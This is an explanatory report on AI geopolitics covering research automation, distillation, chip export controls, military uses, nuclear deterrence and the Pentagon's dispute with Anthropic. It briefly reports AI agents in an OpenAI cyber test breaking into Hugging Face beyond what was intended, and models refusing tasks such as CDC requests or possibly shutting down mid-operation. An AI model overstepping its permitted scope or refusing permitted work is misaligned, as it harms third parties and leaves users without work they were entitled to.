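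The top of the range draws on a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes a fourfold speed-up, that half of software progress counts towards a country's overall technology, and that rivals copy all but a quarter of the leader's extra progress. This gives a λx of about 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If rivals copied all but 5%, λx would be about 0.1, so the result depends on how fast ideas spread to rivals.

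The model also lets a technology lead accelerate without limit, which is a stronger assumption than a steady difference in speed. Sytsma notes that if a follower found it easier to catch up from further behind, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might still be very large.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If some work still needs people, that work limits how much the leader gains from running more AI, as construction limited output in the earlier example of planners and builders. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, but extra AI adds less while people still matter to production.

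Sytsma's model also assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats AI accidents as a normal consequence of competing and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound. A country that raced ahead and had a serious accident could lose a lead that it would keep in Sytsma's model.

### AI that does AI research

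Researchers improve a model by thinking of a change, coding it, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. AI now does a growing share of this work. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

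These figures don't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's calculation, AI would have to do three quarters of the work instantly. But agents can also run experiments that no one would have had time for, so their share of existing work understates what they add.

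A more direct sign comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR studied OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen code from the company itself. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The record covers only one company and doesn't separate AI's contribution from the effects of human ideas or larger training runs. Even so, together with the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, it makes a positive λx much more plausible than it was when Eth and Davidson wrote.

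It is less clear whether this helps the leader more than the follower, because American companies sell the tools that speed up their own research. The Chinese developer MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its internal software work, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. An American lab could keep its best research models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them.

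The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If AI starts improving three times as fast, a country seven months behind will be as far behind in capability as it would have been with a 21-month lag at the old pace. The wider American lead in the December rankings fits this pattern, although part of the increase comes from a change in the index.

### How followers catch up

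The cheapest way to catch up is to download a model. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed a model of the same type, DeepSeek published the parameters of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Any developer in Russia, India or the United States could then build on it. Downloading models keeps countries from falling far behind in what they can use, but they still trail the frontier because the best American models are closed.

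Distillation works on closed models too. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar output. The technique is common and not in itself illegal. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors.

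In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of requests. Many requests went through resellers called "transfer stations", which helped the companies get around the American firms' ban on users in China. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

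A small amount of the right data can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from R1 to make much smaller models far better at mathematics. Even billions of tokens is a small amount in AI training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so ten billion distilled tokens would have been less than 0.1% of the total. The method could also work quickly, if the agencies are right about Moonshot. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and K3 came out five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.

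The advisory is weaker on DeepSeek because its published dates don't fit. It dates the company's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and links it to R1 and V3, but it lists GPT-5 among the copied models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1 came out, so that version of R1 cannot have been trained on its outputs. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

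Sources disagree about how much worse Chinese models would be without distillation. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The practice is widespread. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also used it.

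A developer can only distill a model that already exists and that it can access, so distillation can help it stay only six months behind the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. American companies can also make distillation harder. The three agencies advise them to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, though honest customers who are wrongly suspected could then get worse answers too.

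Espionage could close the gap much faster. A trillion-parameter model fits on a single hard drive, and a thief who copied it would avoid the cost of training it. Designs are also worth stealing. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms.

All these methods spread knowledge far more easily than hardware, which is why Washington has concentrated on chips. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses DeepSeek to argue that a more efficient model can close the gap in capability while leaving the gaps in deployment and infrastructure open.

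### American export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule limited a chip's processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and was legal to sell, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. BIS banned the H800 in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let them go ahead in return for a share of the revenue.

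The US government has also changed its policy on chip exports to the rest of the world. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided all countries into tiers and set different chip limits for each tier. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal also removed a separate export category for the parameters of AI models.

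The largest reversal concerned the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. After a 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, BIS began to consider applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

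Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to sell H200 chips to China. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he argues that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. He has a point, since Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips stay dependent on its software and help pay for its next generation of products. But the same chips let Chinese companies train stronger models and serve more customers, and a follower that is short of chips gains more from each extra one than the leader does.

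China's own government then limited the trade. The first H200s reached China in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer could have up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large imports. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, those chips would have added nearly a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

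On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before, returned as chief executive on 23 November.

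### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. The November rule is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s by the rule's measure of processing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has more than 100 times that much processing power, so the threshold is low enough to cover almost any serious training project. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

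The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government suspects that chips sold there end up in China. Qualifying American companies are exempt. The licence requirement makes it harder for those five countries to build their own AI industries ("Why may less developed states be left out?").

BIS (2026) announced the rule as a limit on access to "super intelligence" chips, its term for AI chips, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, which suggests that the usual process for making these rules had broken down. BIS had spent much of the year approving sales to China,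 and other parts of the government were now using BIS to tighten the rules.

Smuggling is harder to stop than renting because a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars fits on a pallet. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggling has already supplied a large share of China's AI computing power. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

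### What the controls have achieved

US export controls on advanced chips have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Most of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, though American companies would have bought more than Chinese ones anyway, because they had far more money to spend. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

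The controls have had much less visible effect on the best Chinese models, which in mid-2026 were about as many months behind American models as they had been on average since 2023. China might have caught up without the controls, but there is no way to test this. Chinese companies have also made up for some of the missing chips by distilling American models, which Reuters notes could undercut the controls.

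The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. James says Chinese-made chips already dominate their home market, and BCG Henderson Institute (2026), a consultancy's research arm, thinks China is closing the gap in computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output is still only a small fraction of Nvidia's. Chinese chipmakers can dominate a market that Nvidia can barely enter and still make too few chips. For now, Beijing is accepting weaker AI companies in return for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

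The chip shortage may hurt China more as AI takes over research, because research agents need chips too. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth. A Chinese lab can copy an American model's answers for far less, but it can't run thousands of research agents day and night without the chips that export controls restrict.

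## What military advantage do states expect, and why is it hard to separate from the economic one?

Armed forces expect general-purpose AI to help them analyse intelligence, plan strikes, break into enemy networks, operate weapons with less human control and design new weapons faster. American forces have already used AI to plan strikes in a war. Some strategists also think a large enough lead in AI would let one state dominate all others, but this is still theoretical. Nearly all these military uses draw on technology that companies develop mainly for civilian customers, so a government can't easily pursue the military gains without the commercial ones.

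### Intelligence and planning

Intelligence agencies collect far more images, intercepted messages and reports than their analysts can review. A general-purpose model can search this material, summarise it and suggest targets for officers to check. The Pentagon does much of this work on Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. Until 2026 the Pentagon used Claude inside Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

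The clearest wartime example comes from the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven, with a government version of xAI's Grok, supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. The figure doesn't show how accurate the strikes were, or how fast officers would have worked without Grok. It also appeared in court filings while the government was fighting a lawsuit over a data centre, so officials had a reason to stress Grok's military value.

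Ordinary office work may benefit less. One official says in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home can accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, where the official can't build AI agents. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a military can have access to a frontier model and still benefit less from it than a private customer.

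### Cyber operations

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software, write code to exploit it, and move through the network to whatever is worth stealing or disabling. A state's ability to do this has depended on how many skilled people it could hire. An AI model that does the work lets the same staff attack many more systems at once.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. A state with such a model could therefore exploit a newly published flaw before its enemy had installed the fix, but might not build up a large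 stock of flaws that nobody else knew about.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI had not intended. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The incident showed that AI can break into a real company without a person directing it. Military networks are usually harder to reach, though, and few commanders would want a weapon that picks its own targets.

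James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks cyber weapons could make states more cautious. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he writes that officers who suspect an intruder in their networks lose confidence in their plans. When something fails, they can't tell a fault from sabotage. If both sides share this worry, both have a reason not to start a war. But if only one side had AI that could clear intruders from its own systems and disable the enemy's systems, that side could gain a great deal, at least for a short time.

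### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Armies want such weapons partly because jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and partly because one person can't fly hundreds of drones. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 drones from lorries it had smuggled deep into Russia and hit bombers at several airfields. People piloted the drones, but Ukraine's security service said a drone could use AI to continue along a planned route if it lost its signal.

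A small drone usually runs narrow software because it can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs. So there is good evidence that AI can take over part of a drone's flight, but much less evidence that an army gains by letting a general-purpose model decide whom to attack.

The US Air Force is also trying autonomy in larger aircraft. In August 2025 it first flew a prototype of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen suggest that the United States could in the future use such aircraft to cut personnel and its defence budget without losing combat power.

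### Weapons research

AI could speed up weapons design. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, would run an OpenAI reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer and share it with the other two weapons laboratories. Weapons scientists apparently want the tool, but that is only weak evidence that it speeds up their work.

Fearon notes that if AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight well together, a state would still have to build factories, fix production problems and train its forces. Fearon therefore suspects that the most important military gain may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. Military advantage would then depend on much the same factories, engineers and organisational skill as economic growth.

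Researchers have measured AI's help more directly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types. Fearon worries slightly less about governments using biological weapons than about terrorists doing so, because a government has to consider retaliation and the risk of infecting its own people.

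### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest claim is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this claim. AI that improves itself might reach superintelligence quickly, and its owner could then develop new weapons before anyone else could respond. The paper quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

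If military technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a rival seven months behind would lack nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Six years is a useful military lead, but armies have often fought well with equipment much older than their enemy's. The leader would need a much longer lead, or a weapon its rival could not counter, to dominate a major power.

The evidence that progress will speed up this much is mostly expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also note that new ideas might be slow to get through procurement and production, and that spies might soon erase any lead. President Trump has nevertheless declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

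### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to domination. The United States, Russia and China each try to maintain a second-strike capability, meaning enough hidden or protected weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. Some analysts fear that AI could take this away by locating submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Submarines and launchers leave faint traces in sonar recordings, satellite images and radio signals, and AI could combine far more of this data than human analysts can.

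Fearon replies that the attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right in an operation it could never test. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys, moving its launchers at random or keeping bombers in the air. Fearon adds that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could even move them into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

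A missile shield would face similar problems. An attacker can fire more missiles, add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a state could also hide small nuclear bombs in a rival's territory in advance, and cites Ukraine's smuggled drones as a sign of how hard this would be to prevent.

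The arithmetic above would not hold if a cyberattack could disable every launcher at once, because the chances of losing each one would no longer be independent. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed code tables. Disabling the enemy's communications would also give an attacker only a short time, in which it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

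Some of these countermeasures are slow. A state can send more submarines to sea within days, but designing and building a new class can take more than a decade. If AI improved fast enough, a rival's deterrent could be weaker than usual for a time. Fearon accepts that this could happen, and that trying to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. But the leader would still have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. That makes a deliberate first strike unlikely, though much less is certain if superintelligence arrives.

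### Why fear could be enough

AI could make war more likely even if it doesn't make a successful first strike possible, because leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. Suppose one country's leaders think a rival has used AI to locate their missile launchers. In a crisis, they may fear losing the missiles if they wait, so they prepare them for launch. The rival sees the preparations and can't tell whether they are defensive. Each side now has more reason to attack first, even though neither wanted a war and the rival may never have located the launchers.

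Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is a more likely danger than a planned surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

AI also makes these fears hard to calm, because satellites can count missile silos but can't measure how well a rival's software finds submarines. To prove that its software does this poorly, a government would have to reveal secrets about how it searches. States may therefore disagree widely about who is stronger, and both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

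Shorter warning times could also tempt governments to let AI make more decisions. Several states have given assurances that people will control nuclear launches, and Trump and Xi have issued a statement on human control ("What have governments agreed so far?"). But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. A state that feared falling behind could also attack its rival's data centres before the rival's AI was ready ("Could limits on advanced AI be checked and enforced?").

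### Can a nuclear-armed state afford to fall behind?

If AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state has less reason to race. Lonergan and Jensen set out a strategy of restraint under which the United States remains secure even if China gains in AI. On this view, a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security at home. They still want the United States to lead in AI, but mainly for economic reasons.

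North Korea gives this view some support. Its economy is tiny next to America's and it has far fewer nuclear weapons, but the United States has been unable to invade it safely or make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where strength and skill decide the result, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

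The same comparison helps explain why nuclear weapons don't protect everything a state values. A threat to risk nuclear war over a remote island or a hacked port is hard to believe. The leader in AI could use better targeting and cyber weapons to win disputes of this size, or to defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could then lose access to the Taiwanese factories that make its AI chips, even if it were safe from invasion itself.

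Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain, but it gives states little reason to race, because a state that built something so far beyond human understanding might not be able to control it ("When is it in a state's own interest to hold back?").

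### The same industry serves both

A government that accepted the case for restraint and wanted AI only for growth would still have much of what its armed forces need. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs visible facilities. Civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way, which makes inspections difficult (see "Could limits on advanced AI be checked and enforced?").

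The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. All three started as commercial products, and customers and investors pay for most of their development. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, a thousandth of the $100 billion that CSIS says Amazon alone invested in AI infrastructure in 2025. Few governments could pay for a separate military industry on that scale, and one that tried would compete with companies for the same chips and engineers.

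Commercial AI also reaches the armed forces indirectly, because their contractors use it to write software. The US government found it hard to separate commercial from military use even when it was trying to remove Anthropic's products from the military. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told a court that a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a military national security system.

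### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute began over who decides how the military may use a commercial model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

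In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not have a veto over military decisions.

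On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth publicly told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations, under two laws, followed in early March.

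Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also kept seeking a contract with Anthropic right after the designation, and the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

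On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November.

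The majority's worry is reasonable for AI in general, since training can make a model refuse a task even if its maker has no access to the model. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Lin found that Anthropic had no remote access to the military version of Claude and that its monitoring software could not intervene, so there was little evidence that Claude was more likely to fail than the models that replaced it.

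By 10 September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, its technology chief. Vincent quotes Michael as calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took until October because Claude was built into several systems. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir supplies Maven. But the Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were all selling models it could use instead. A country with only one frontier developer would have had to accept that company's terms, force it to comply or use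 a weaker model.

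## What do the United States, China and Russia each want from AI?

The US government wants American companies to dominate the world's AI market and the US military to stay ahead of every rival. The Chinese government wants AI in almost every part of its economy, running on technology that the United States can't cut off. The Russian government wants to avoid depending on foreign models and to use AI in its war against Ukraine, but it has far less money and far fewer chips than the other two. None of the three has published a plan to build AGI by a set date, although leading companies in the United States and China say that AGI or superintelligence is their goal.

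### The United States

*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, sets out the Trump administration's aims. In a quotation at the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, compare the contest to the space race and predict that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

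Much of the plan deals with the adoption of AI, which is slower than the space race and has no finishing line that one government agency could cross. In the text reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the White House says good models and tools are already available but "limited and slow adoption" is holding AI back, especially in large organisations such as hospitals. It wants regulators to let firms try AI in supervised trials, and NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic jobs. This approach is closer to Jeffrey Ding's view of how countries grow strong than to the talk of a race.

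Companies provide nearly all the money for American AI. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, nearly 200 times as much. The government therefore works mainly by removing obstacles for companies. The plan speeds up permits for data centres, opens federal land to them, and tells agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states whose AI rules they find burdensome.

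It also promotes exports. The Biden administration tried to protect the American lead mostly by controlling who could buy chips, while CNAS (2025) describes Trump's approach as spreading American AI abroad. Under an executive order signed with the plan, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for a foreign buyer. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* says the government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. The White House reasons that a country that can't get American AI will buy a rival's and come to depend on it.

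This can conflict with export controls. Washington wants Malaysian data-centre companies as customers, but Chinese firms could rent chips through them. The November 2026 licensing rule suggests that, for now, Washington is more worried about China than about losing these customers.

The plan orders the government to list military tasks to automate, both in offices and on the battlefield, to compare regularly how fast rival militaries adopt AI, and to make agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a target of getting the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. This depends heavily on the companies' consent, as the dispute with Anthropic shows.

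America's main constraint is electricity. The White House concedes in the plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the 2024 figure and about 9% of the country's demand. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Most of it was solar and wind, which run only part of the time, so the figure overstates the extra power a data centre could count on.

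By late 2026 the administration was also divided. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that he said would "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The task force has 120 days to recommend a policy.

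*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps on the task force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks and Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow American companies. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, told Curi that nobody disagreed with the president that "we need to win".

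### The call for a Manhattan Project

The boldest official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

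The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority for scarce supplies. The commission didn't say how much to spend or on what, as *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) pointed out. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who covers AI and geopolitics, called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare".

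The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weaker than it sounds. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by 1945, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. Four American companies plan to spend about 20 times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 without government direction. A government programme could still add things that money doesn't buy, such as secrecy, tighter security against spies, faster permits for power stations and control over who gets the result. But it would also show Beijing that Washington was trying to get AGI first for military reasons.

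Congress has not created the programme. Trump used the same comparison in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to AI models, but it aims to speed up science. The commission now treats AI as a contest over the whole industry. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers China's attempt to control the technology "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to finished models.

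### China

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the AI industry itself and 10 trillion for related business. Since then China has shifted its emphasis to using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, asking ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy's target is for more than 70% of certain key areas to be using AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It also aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

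Officials could meet targets like these without much changing. A phone that runs a small model can count as an AI device, and a ministry can count an office that installed a chatbot nobody uses. But the choice of target does show that Beijing rewards provincial governors when factories adopt AI, not when a model scores higher on a mathematics test.

Beijing cares about adoption partly because China's working-age population is shrinking, and Kahl and Mitre note that its leaders see automation as an answer. China already installs more industrial robots than any other country. Its current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes "embodied AI", or AI that controls robots and other machines, a major priority. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce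 training data. China has the suppliers for this because robots use many of the same batteries, sensors and motors as electric cars. American firms lead in some of the software, but Chan expects them to find large-scale production harder.

The Chinese state invests more money in AI than the American state does, but Chinese companies have much less to spend than American ones. A new state-backed Chinese venture capital fund aims to invest $138 billion in robotics and other technologies over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year, partly from local governments and private investors. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

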